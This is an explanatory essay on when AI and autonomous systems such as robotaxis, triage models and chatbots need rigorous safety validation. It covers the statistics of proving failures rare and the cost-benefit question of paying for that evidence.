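# When AI Systems Need Rigorous Safety Validation and When They Cannot Afford It

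## What is rigorous safety validation, and when is it a functional requirement?

Safety validation means gathering evidence that a system is acceptably safe in real use. Engineers developed it for machines that can kill people when they fail, such as aircraft, nuclear reactors and railway signals, and now also apply it to AI products, from driverless taxis to software that reads medical scans. The makers of some of these products must produce this evidence before they can sell them or put them on the road. Most AI products have no such requirement, and few of their developers could afford validation on that scale.

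A system counts as safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or do comparable harm. Commercial aviation shows how far the discipline can go. In the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee of engineers put the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. (How anyone could establish so small a number by testing is a statistical problem of its own.)

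### The basic terms

A hazard is a condition of the system in which an accident can happen. The textbook chapter *Safety*, written for people who build products with machine learning, gives the example of a delivery robot that is going too fast along a pavement and has not recognised the pedestrians on it. This is a hazard even if the robot hits nobody. Engineers work on the hazard because they can design against it but cannot control who is walking past.

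Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and in the simplest version one multiplies the two:

risk = probability of the harm × severity of the harm

In an example from the International Electrotechnical Commission's overview of safety engineering (IEC, 2022), a plant without protection would have an accident that kills one person about once in 10 years. A protective device that cuts the frequency by a factor of 80 brings it to once in 800 years. The accident would be just as deadly, but expected deaths fall from 0.1 to 0.00125 a year. The risk left after all safety measures are in place is called residual risk. It never reaches zero, so somebody has to decide how much of it to tolerate. The National Academies committee stresses that the tolerable level depends on the setting. More risk may be acceptable on a military flight than on a commercial one in the same aircraft,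 and the Wright brothers accepted far more than any airline passenger would.

The multiplication doesn't show how risk is distributed, however. Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a legal scholar, consider an automated driving system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Many people would call the system unacceptable even though total risk fell. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) therefore propose treating safety as a set of constraints that a system must satisfy, usually including low total risk. This makes validation harder, because a good average is no longer enough to show that a system is safe.

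Any claim of safety also holds only for certain conditions. The operational domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, which for a self-driving car might be certain roads, up to a certain speed, in certain weather. Tests on dry streets in Phoenix can support a claim that the car is safe on those streets, but they provide little evidence that it is safe in snow.

Newcomers often confuse verification with validation. Verification checks a system against its written specification, while validation also has to catch errors in the specification itself. Such errors are common. The IEC overview cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems, in which a faulty specification was the primary cause in 44% and faulty design or implementation in only 15%. The sample is small and comes from chemical plants and machinery, but the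 problem is probably worse for AI because a learned model has no meaningful specification of its function, as the chapter *Safety* points out. For example, nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian. With so little to verify against, AI systems have to rely more on validation.

Robotaxis in San Francisco illustrate a gap in the specification. A car that meets a situation it cannot handle may stop where it is. Stopping is a sensible way to avoid a crash and may be what the designers intended, but the stopped car could block a fire engine. Koopman and Widen report that the city's emergency services counted at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, a figure that later rose to 74.

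Safety also differs from reliability, which is how seldom a component fails. A safe system seldom harms anyone, even when its components do fail. The chapter *Safety* gives an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A tank with thinner walls and a relief valve may be safer. Similarly, a more accurate AI model makes fewer mistakes, but the harm from each remaining mistake depends on the rest of the system, so nobody can validate a model's safety by examining the model alone.

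Engineers often set out the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The argument breaks one large claim ("this car is acceptably safe on these streets") into smaller ones until each can be supported by a field trial, an inspection, a proof or an expert's opinion. A reviewer then checks whether the evidence supports each small claim, whether the small claims add up to the large one, and whether any are missing. Much of this is judgement, and the chapter *Safety* reports the criticism that reviewers tend to accept the argument they are given and not look for hazards its writers forgot. A safety case is also never quite finished. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses autonomous vehicles in the state, removed the word "completed" from its legal definition of a safety case.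 The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that manufacturers must keep refining the document throughout the life of the system.

Safety validation is rigorous when the team sets the tolerable risk and the operational domain before seeing the results, searches for hazards as well as measuring average performance, and gathers enough evidence that an outsider could fairly try to refute the safety case and would fail. Testing a chatbot on a few hundred questions before launch is useful, but it falls well short of this.

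### Functional and non-functional requirements

Software engineers divide requirements into two groups. Functional requirements define what a system should do, and non-functional requirements cover the rest, including how well it should do it (*BT-APE*, 2026). For example, "the app shall transfer money between accounts" is functional, and "the transfer shall take under two seconds" is non-functional. Safety is usually classed as non-functional, along with speed and ease of use. The main international standard on software quality likewise added safety to its list of nine quality characteristics separately from functional suitability, which covers whether the product has the functions its users need (ISO/IEC, 2023).

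The line between functional and non-functional requirements is less firm than textbooks suggest. *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?* (2016) examined requirements that practitioners had labelled non-functional and found that about 22% described functions in the classical sense.

Here, validation counts as a functional requirement when the product cannot do its job, or cannot be put into use at all, without it. This stretches the ordinary usage, because a functional requirement is normally something that software does, while validation is something that developers do. The broader usage is helpful because it separates two situations that the label "non-functional" lumps together. A banking app that is slow still works, though less well, while a driverless taxi is not commercially viable as a driverless service if nobody has any reason to trust it without a driver.

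The similar-sounding term "functional safety" has a different, established meaning in engineering. The IEC defines it as the part of overall safety that depends on a system or piece of equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. Omron's *What Is Functional Safety?*, a guide from a maker of industrial controls, repeats the standard example. A sensor that cuts the power before an electric motor overheats is functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation around the same motor protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety, because it doesn't respond to any input. The term describes how a protection works, not whether someone must prove that it works before the motor can be sold. A regulator could well require that proof for the insulation too.

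### How validation becomes a functional requirement

Sometimes a product's function is to act safely without human supervision. Besides steering, a human driver copes with objects that no engineer foresaw, makes way for ambulances, obeys the law, and notices when conditions exceed what the car can handle, such as a sudden downpour on a day forecast to be sunny. A lane-keeping aid can leave all of that to the driver. Koopman and Widen argue that removing the driver transfers all of these duties to the technical system, including recognising when it has left its operational domain and responding acceptably.

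A driverless car has to be safe to do its job, but its operator can't responsibly decide to use it without validation. The software is the same before and after the tests, so if the car is safe, it will carry passengers safely whether or not anyone has shown it. But the operator is selling a ride without a driver and has to decide when to take the driver out. Without evidence that the car is safe, the operator must either risk other people's lives or keep paying someone to sit behind the wheel.

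Validation can also become a requirement because someone who can keep the product off the market insists on it. Aviation authorities will not certify an airliner without evidence about its software, for which the usual standard is DO-178C, and the airline cannot carry passengers without that certification. This applies even though pilots supervise the software and it would compute the same outputs without the documentation. An insurer can have the same effect by refusing cover, as can a large buyer by requiring evidence in its contracts. These demands are less binding than law because a maker can sometimes find another insurer or buyer.

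In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. The safety case must cover the entire driving task, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the technical text. European Union law on type approval, the procedure that clears a vehicle model for sale, requires documents showing that the automated driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime.

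California's rules are the most concrete. Under the version that the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* (2026) announced in April, a manufacturer of light vehicles must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, and must prepare a safety case, before it may apply to run a commercial driverless service. The law firm Covington notes in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that the manufacturer must then seek a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, including a change to the days of the week the cars operate, and that each modified permit requires more mileage and more documents. Covington advises companies to allow for that delay when they plan technical changes.

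A system can need regulatory approval even when it needs less proof of safety to do its job. Salisbury (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*, described how Tesla renamed its "FSD" driving system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe with the aim of gaining approval in the EU and the UK. A system that assists a driver can work with a person watching, so it needs much less proof to do its job than a driverless taxi does, but it still needs approval to enter the market.

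### Four products with the validation removed

A simple way to sort products is to ask what would be left without the validation. The software and the ordinary tests of whether it works would be unchanged, but the evidence that would justify relying on it for safety would be gone.

Validation is a functional requirement for a driverless taxi on every reading of the term. Without it, the company has no permit, and its car full of expensive sensors still needs a paid driver, which makes it a worse business than an ordinary taxi.

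By contrast, an internal document summariser, which condenses reports for a company's own staff, works without rigorous safety validation and has almost certainly never had it. Staff can open the original document when a summary looks odd, and a bad summary mostly wastes time.

A customer-support chatbot that answers questions about deliveries and refunds fairly clearly doesn't need a safety case before it goes live. Its owner will want to know how often its answers are wrong, since wrong answers lose money and goodwill, but that is a matter of quality. This conclusion depends on the chatbot's narrow operational domain. If a pharmacy uses the same chatbot and customers start asking it about doses, it does need a safety case, even though its code has not changed. The same is true of a summariser whose users begin to plan maintenance at a chemical plant from its summaries.

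The hospital triage model, which ranks arriving patients by urgency, is a hard case. If its ranking alone decides who waits, it has to act safely without a person checking, so validation is a functional requirement, as it is for the taxi. If a nurse assesses each patient first and uses the ranking as a second opinion, much of the product is still useful without validation. The law may require validation in either case. According to the chapter *Safety*, the US Food and Drug Administration requires evidence of the model's reliability, a clinical trial of the whole product and proof of sound engineering practice before it approves a novel medical device that uses machine learning. The IEC says its safety standard can cover decision-support tools where wrong results affect safety. But a triage model needs approval only if the regulator treats it as a medical device, and the regulator may treat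 a tool that a hospital builds for its own use differently from one that a company sells.

The nurse is also a weaker safeguard than the hospital's policy suggests, because people who supervise a machine that is usually right tend to stop checking it. Koopman and Widen describe a US investigation into at least 14 crashes in which cars with driving automation hit emergency vehicles, causing 15 injuries and one death. Human drivers were supposed to be paying attention. The cars were eventually recalled because the system did too little to keep drivers attentive and operated outside the conditions it was meant for. If busy nurses come to accept the triage model's ranking without looking, the model is acting alone, whatever the policy, and it needs more validation even though nobody decided to change how it is used.

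So the test gives a clear answer when removing validation would take away all of the product's value or none of it, but not when it would take away only some. The answer also depends on place and date, and sometimes on a rule that no evidence could satisfy. Until April 2026, for example, California banned autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more from its roads.

### Dangerous products that nobody has to validate

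The test measures what a product needs in order to exist and be used, which often doesn't match how much harm it can do. The chapter *Safety* observes that developers outside the traditional safety-critical fields pay little attention to safety, and calls this a mistake. Its examples include model-curated social media feeds that contribute to mental health problems. Such a feed can launch without a safety case because it works and sells advertising without one, and the people it harms mostly don't decide whether to ship it.

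That last point explains much of the disagreement. Without evidence of safety, the operator of a driverless taxi loses the business, but the operator of a recommendation system or a chatbot may lose nothing for years while users bear the residual risk, which nobody has measured. "Not required" therefore describes a team's obligations and its budget. Whether validation is needed depends on what the system could do to someone, how often and how badly. A rough first answer takes little work. The chapter *Safety* considers categories such as "unlikely" and "very severe" usually good enough to pick out the hazards that need attention first.

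## How much testing does it take to show that failures are rare?

A test series without failures doesn't prove that the system never fails. A delivery robot that hits someone on average once in 200 trips will still complete 100 trips without an accident about 60% of the time. Luck becomes a less plausible explanation as the run without accidents gets longer, and a short calculation shows how much less plausible.

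### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the system fails on any one trial. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and if the trials are independent, it passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers usually want a system that is too dangerous to accept to have at most a 5% chance of passing, so they solve:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If trials are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. This is called the rule of three. After 300 trials without failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Claiming a rate below one in a million takes three million trials without failure, which is very expensive if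 each trial is a long run by an AI agent.

The "95%" means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean run (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that this system's failure rate is below the limit. About 0.7/p trials are enough for 50% confidence, while 99% confidence requires about 4.6/p.

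The test is also hard on good systems. One that is twice as safe as the limit gets through 3/p trials without failure only 22% of the time, and even one that is ten times as safe fails at least once in about a quarter of attempts. So it makes sense to plan for a few failures. If the plan allows one, the tester needs the chance of zero or one failures to be 5%:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

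This gives n of about 4.7/p. Allowing two failures raises it to about 6.3/p. The tester has to choose the number of allowed failures in advance. If the tester plans for no failures, sees one and then extends the test to 4.7/p, a system right at the limit gets two chances to pass and will pass about 7.6% of the time. The tester also can't repair failures during the test, because repairs would change the system being tested.

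### How many miles a self-driving car would need

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, is the best-known use of this arithmetic. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance an autonomous fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph covers about 22 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years.

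Measuring the death rate takes far longer than bounding it. When rare events occur independently, a count of x events typically varies by about √x, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96√x. As a fraction of the count, that is 1.96/√x. To get the margin down to 20%, x must be (1.96/0.2)², or about 96. The test fleet would therefore have to be involved in about 96 deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock's results for less severe events are much more encouraging:

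| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
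| Rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The last row depends heavily on how much safer the car is. If it cuts deaths by 5% instead of 20%, the required test distance rises from 11 billion miles to 215 billion.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 thread on an engineers' mailing list, the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400 years "just silly" and asked why the fleet had only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. (By the same arithmetic, 275 million would take about five months.) Strigini (2025) replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether test-driving could justify mass operation before it began. A company with 100,000 cars on public roads has already been allowed to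 operate at scale. Jones is right that the number of years depends on fleet size, and Waymo's robotaxis have since covered a distance of the same order as the 275 million miles, though mostly in commercial service. But a bigger fleet doesn't reduce the number of miles needed, and somebody has to bear the risk while the cars drive them.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has a much harder target. Under US guidance, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, derives this figure from an example airliner type with 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in all. If the design has 100 possible failures that could each bring down an aircraft, and none should happen in the life of the fleet, each can be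 allowed about once in a billion hours.

By the rule of three, this takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli of NASA did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They used a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, and calculated only the average wait for the first failure. That wait was about 114,000 years with ten copies on test and 114 years with 10,000. They added that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

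An alternative is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement with a reliability growth model. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to under 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs, but the 23rd would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

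Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Its average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Testing finds the faults that often cause errors first, leaving many that rarely do. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

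Redundancy doesn't solve this problem either. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), an earlier version of their paper, Butler and Finelli consider three separately written programs that vote on each output. If each program fails on one input in a million and they fail independently, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But to show that the failures are independent, testers would have to measure how often two programs fail together, and measuring such a low rate would again take too much testing. There is also good reason to doubt that they are independent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are difficult for everyone, so separate teams tend to get the same ones wrong.

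Statistical testing is still useful in some cases. Rushby considers it feasible down to a failure rate of about one in 10,000, and engineers have used it on the protection system of a nuclear reactor. Butler and Finelli also found an exception for systems that rarely have to act but are quick to test. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing can reach the target in 16 days. Many ordinary AI products have modest targets. If a team can tolerate one bad output in 1,000, it needs 3,000 representative trials without a failure, which may well be practical.

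In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), subtitled "20 years on", Littlewood and Strigini stood by the basic message of their earlier argument. Computers had become fast enough to simulate very long tests, so the doubt had moved from the number of trials to whether the simulated environment was realistic and whether the program that marked each result as right or wrong could be trusted. They also clarified that they had only shown how much evidence each claim needs, although they were commonly cited as setting a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for.

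Aviation's safety record is the best argument against worrying too much about this. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reports that in nearly 30 years no airliner was lost in passenger service because software developed to the DO-178B or DO-178C standard failed to implement its requirements correctly. This does not cover the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the software did what its requirements specified. The standard does not require a measured failure rate. Strigini replied in the 2025 thread that a good record shows in hindsight that most aircraft types were safe, while a certifier has to decide whether a new type is one of the rare exceptions. Aviation may well have achieved its target, but its engineers did not know this from testing, and a new industry without that history has less evidence to rely on.

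### What prior evidence adds

The rule of three uses only the test results. Engineers also know how a system was designed, how it performed in simulation and how similar products have performed. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge as a prior, the probability an assessor gives to a claim before the test. The assessor then uses the test results to update the prior to a posterior, the probability after the test.

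Zhao and colleagues reworked the RAND example in this way. To avoid priors that are convenient but too optimistic, they asked the assessor for one main judgement, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is 100 times safer than a human driver", and assumed the worst about everything else. In the worst case, there is a 10% probability that the car is slightly more dangerous than a human driver, because such a car is the hardest to tell from an acceptable one.

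The arithmetic is simplest in odds. A car that is 100 times safer than people will almost certainly drive n miles without a death, for the distances that matter here. A car with the human death rate p does so with probability of about e^(−pn). So a clean run multiplies the odds in favour of the safe car by about e^(pn):

odds after the test ≈ odds before the test × e^(pn)

An assessor who wants to be 95% confident needs odds of 19 to 1. Someone who starts out 90% confident has odds of 9 to 1, so the driving only has to roughly double them, which takes 69 million miles. Someone who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9 and needs them to grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles. Zhao and colleagues report these distances, compared with 275 million miles by the RAND method. An uncomfortable consequence of the formula is that someone who starts at 95% needs no miles.

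The conclusion therefore depends on the prior whenever testing is short compared with the claim. Littlewood and Strigini give a starker example, in which an observer wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure but has tested it for only 1,000. In one of the cases they work out, the observer would have to give it a 46% chance before the test, which raises that to only 50%. If the observer starts with no useful prior, a period without failure gives even odds of another period of the same length, so even odds on a billion hours require a billion hours of testing.

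A strong prior can be legitimate, but someone has to justify it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence could come from simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can check by conventional methods. Rushby discusses "possibly perfect" software. A perfect program never fails, so a program's chance of failing on a given demand cannot exceed the chance that it is imperfect. If engineers could justify 99.9% confidence that a program is perfect, they could claim a failure probability of at most one in 1,000 per demand. That level of confidence seems plausible for a small, formally verified safety monitor (one mathematically proved correct) but not for the neural network it monitors.

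Even a perfect track record gives limited assurance. With no prior knowledge of a development method's success rate, the estimated chance that its next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in n attempts. After eight successes, that is 90%, which is far too low for an airliner.

### Where the assumptions break

The calculations so far have assumed that the system and conditions stay the same and that the human failure rate is known. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) wrote that these assumptions fail for driverless cars because companies update the software, the environment changes, the human baseline is uncertain, and companies have an incentive to choose one that makes their cars look safer. He added that a good overall rate can hide concentrated risks, as in the earlier example of a system that halves total deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths.

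Software updates are probably the most damaging of these. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), testing supports a reliability claim only if it used the same version of the software that the claim covers. On a strict reading, a 100-car fleet that gets new software every week can count only about 420,000 miles toward each version. Even if the fleet drives all those miles without a crash, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 710 crashes per 100 million miles, nearly four times the reported human rate.

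Chambers (2025) argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that changing one line of code or one parameter of a neural network voids the accumulated test hours. His example is a Cloudflare outage in July 2019, when one bad firewall rule took down a large part of the internet. Daniels and Tudor, who are a little more lenient, would restart the count unless the developer can justify treating the earlier data as still valid.

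Zhao and colleagues calculate how much testing an updated system needs when the previous version has a good record. Suppose version A has driven its required 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99% sure that version B is no worse. B still needs about 19 million miles of its own. If the assessor is only 80% sure, B needs about 170 million, which is more than A needed. B needs more because the assessor had independent reasons to trust A, but the only reason to trust B is the comparison with A, and no amount of driving by A can remove the 20% doubt about whether B is worse.

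The same reasoning applies when the software stays fixed and the conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios counted for about as much as 120 summer ones, and the benefit levelled off as winter evidence accumulated. The paper leaves cases where the software also changes to future work.

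Conditions can also change in ways nobody has thought of. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by 28 February 2020. The rule of three would bound its failure rate at about one in 11,700 hours, and it would fail the next day. Running many copies in parallel wouldn't help, since they would all fail on the same date. The trials are not really independent. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) make a similar point about a car's successive decisions, which are at best approximately independent. They also show that when failure logs don't distinguish missed hazards from false alarms, even analysts who try to use them cautiously can make dangerously optimistic claims.

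The uncertainty in the human baseline is larger than the 20% differences the tests try to detect. Kalra and Paddock note that the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and that the figure includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, but perhaps 382 when unreported crashes are included. A self-driving car with 300 recorded crashes per 100 million miles would be worse than human drivers by the first figure and better by the second.

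This leaves a lot of room for selective comparison. Koopman mentions companies that count only crashes that were mostly the car's fault, or only those that led to a paid insurance claim, and comparisons of easy driving with an average that includes hard driving. According to the website Driverless Future (2016), about a quarter of US driving takes place on interstate highways, but only about 12% of fatal accidents happen there. A car that drives only on interstates and is as safe as the people around it would therefore look about twice as safe as the average driver.

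Most of these problems make a safety claim weaker than the simple calculation suggests. Strigini agrees that the assumption of an unchanging system is normally wrong, but still finds the calculation useful because it shows the most a company could claim in the best case. If the company claims more than that, there is no need to argue about the details.

### Does the RAND argument misuse statistics?

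In a 2016 article, Driverless Future called RAND's conclusions "untenable in this form" and made several objections. I think one is mostly right and the others are weaker than they look.

The smallest objection is that Kalra and Paddock divided deaths by miles, although one crash can kill several people and the number of deaths depends on more than the driver. Driverless Future counts fatal crashes instead, which gives 1.03 per 100 million miles. The correction is fair, but it raises the required distance from 275 million miles to 291 million.

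Driverless Future also objects that a self-driving car has no constant failure rate. When one car crashes, the company can fix the fault in every car, and if the crash suggests that the whole model is unsafe, it can ground the fleet at once. Both are advantages over a product that is hard to recall. But a fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nothing limits how much worse a bad fix can make a system. Grounding limits the harm after a failure, which is a reason to release cars gradually, but it is not evidence that the cars were safe beforehand.

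Another objection is that delay also kills people, because those who would have used a safer car keep driving themselves. This is true if the car is safer, but the test was meant to determine that. The objection affects how much uncertainty a regulator should accept, but not how many test miles it takes to show that failures are rare.

Kalra and Paddock claimed less than their critics suggest. The blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* points out that they said road testing alone would not be enough, and that commentators took this to mean that nobody could ever test self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock recommended adding simulation, pilot studies and accelerated testing, which includes methods such as importance sampling. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, found nothing outdated in their questions or calculations, and expected a Bayesian version to give similar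 results.

The best objection, made in Driverless Future, is that a car much better than people at avoiding ordinary crashes is probably also better at avoiding fatal ones, so testers can learn a good deal from a few million miles. This is reasonable, and the table above shows how much testing it could save. But it depends on an assumption about the ratio of ordinary crashes to fatal ones. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. If an automated car had half as many crashes but each was three times as likely to kill someone, it would cause 50% more deaths. Driverless Future concedes that the relationship will differ for self-driving cars, but says it is hard to imagine that it would differ that much. This is a fairly sensible prior, but crash data cannot confirm it until the fleet has had enough severe crashes to estimate the ratio.

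## When is the cost of validation worth paying?

How much testing a system needs depends on the failure rate that someone will tolerate, and that rate depends partly on money. Suppose people use a system N times a year, each harmful failure does L dollars of damage, and whoever sets the standard will accept at most B dollars of damage a year. If each use fails with probability p, the expected damage is N × p × L a year. Setting this equal to B gives the tolerable failure rate:

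p = B / (NL)

By the rule of three, a tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure to support a claim that the rate is this low. If each test costs c dollars, the evidence costs about:

3c / p = 3cNL / B

### Three illustrative cases

The figures below are invented, but the robotaxi figures are close to the official US value of preventing a death and the death rate of human drivers.

| | Support chatbot | Hospital triage model | Robotaxi |
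|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a year (N) | 10,000 conversations | 2,000 patients | 1 billion miles |
| Loss per harmful failure (L) | $50 | $500,000 | $14 million |
| Tolerated loss a year (B) | $5,000 | $100,000 | $140 million |
| Tolerable failure rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Tests needed, with no failures | 300 | 30,000 | 300 million |
| Cost per test (c) | $5 | $20 | $3 |
| Cost of the evidence | $1,500 | $600,000 | $900 million |
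| Cost per use, spread over ten years | 1.5 cents | $30 | 9 cents |

The chatbot's owner can get the evidence by paying someone to read 300 conversations. Validation costs the robotaxi company far more, but the company can spread that cost over ten billion miles, which adds 45 cents to a five-mile ride.

The hospital is in the worst position. Its validation costs far less than the robotaxi company's, but it has only 20,000 patients over ten years to spread the cost across. It also needs experts to grade 30,000 cases, which is as many patients as it sees in 15 years.

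The reason is easier to see if we express the tolerated loss per use, as b = B/N. This is 50 cents per conversation for the chatbot, $50 per patient for the hospital and 14 cents per mile for the robotaxi. The evidence then costs 3cL/b, which doesn't depend on N. A small operator has to buy as much evidence as a large one that works to the same standard, but has fewer customers to pay for it. A robotaxi company that drives only 10 million miles a year would still need 300 million test miles. Spread over ten years of driving, the tests would cost $9 a mile, probably more than passengers would pay.

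Validation is therefore hardest to afford when the stakes are high and the system is used on a small scale. If 100 hospitals used the same model and could rely on the same evidence, the cost would fall to 30 cents per patient. Patients differ between hospitals, though, so each hospital would probably still need some tests of its own. The cost per use would not fall with scale if the public tolerated only a fixed number of deaths however many people used the system, because B would then stay the same as N grew.

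These bills are also optimistic. Each assumes that the system passes on the first attempt, and none includes new tests after a software update.

### Evidence is worth buying only if it can change a decision

Test results help only if someone would act on them. After a bad result, they might fix the system, restrict its use or withhold it. After a good one, they might use it more widely. A company that would launch on the same day whatever the tests showed gets no safety from them.

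This limits how much evidence can be worth. Suppose the hospital is inclined to use its triage model but sees a 10% chance that the model makes harmful errors at ten times the tolerated rate. Such a model would do $1 million of harm in a year, and it might well take a year for anyone to notice the pattern. A perfect test would have a 10% chance of preventing that harm, so it is worth $100,000 on average, which is less than the $600,000 the full test costs.

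But a smaller test can catch a model that bad. A model that fails once in 1,000 cases would fail at least once in a 3,000-case test 95% of the time. That test costs $60,000 and prevents $95,000 of expected harm. It also produces false alarms. A model right at the tolerated limit would fail at least once in about a quarter of such tests, and doctors would have to look into the failure before deciding what to do. The smaller test also can't support a claim of one failure in 10,000. If a regulator requires that claim, the hospital must pay for the full test or do without the model.

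A robotaxi company, by contrast, gains when the result is good, because it can then remove the paid driver it would otherwise keep in the car. If drivers cost $1 a mile (another invented figure), a company driving a billion miles a year would save $1 billion a year by removing them, and would recover the $900 million cost of the evidence in less than a year. A company can therefore have a strong commercial reason to validate even if it cares little about the harm it might do.

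### Rules for how much to spend

Deciding how much a safety measure is worth requires comparing money with lives. US agencies do this with the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to reduce their chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $14.2 million. This is the latest figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The figure took effect in March 2026 for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department raises it as prices and real incomes grow, and uses it to judge regulations and investments.

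The choice of L matters a great deal for the triage model. A loss of $500,000 per harmful error corresponds to one death in about 28 such errors, ignoring other injuries. If every such error killed someone, L would be $14.2 million and the evidence would cost about $17 million.

Britain requires employers and other duty-holders to spend more on safety than a simple cost-benefit comparison would justify. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's workplace safety regulator, the courts held in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949) and other cases that a practicable safety measure can be ruled out only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The courts have never said what ratio is "gross", and HSE has no formula for it. As a rule of thumb, its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for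 high ones.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* describes a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, with an estimated chance of one in 100,000 a year. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life would prevent only £9,283 of expected harm at 2003 values. If spending can be up to 10 times the benefit, it might be reasonable to spend about £93,000.

That seems very little for an accident that could kill 20 people, and the result depends heavily on the estimate of one in 100,000. If the true chance were one in 1,000, the same method would justify spending £9.3 million. A chemical engineer may have decades of data on valves and pressure vessels to support such an estimate, but the developer of a new AI system usually has nothing comparable. HSE expects companies to vary uncertain inputs and check whether the conclusion still holds. It also doesn't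 let them use the calculation to avoid established good practice or a legal duty.

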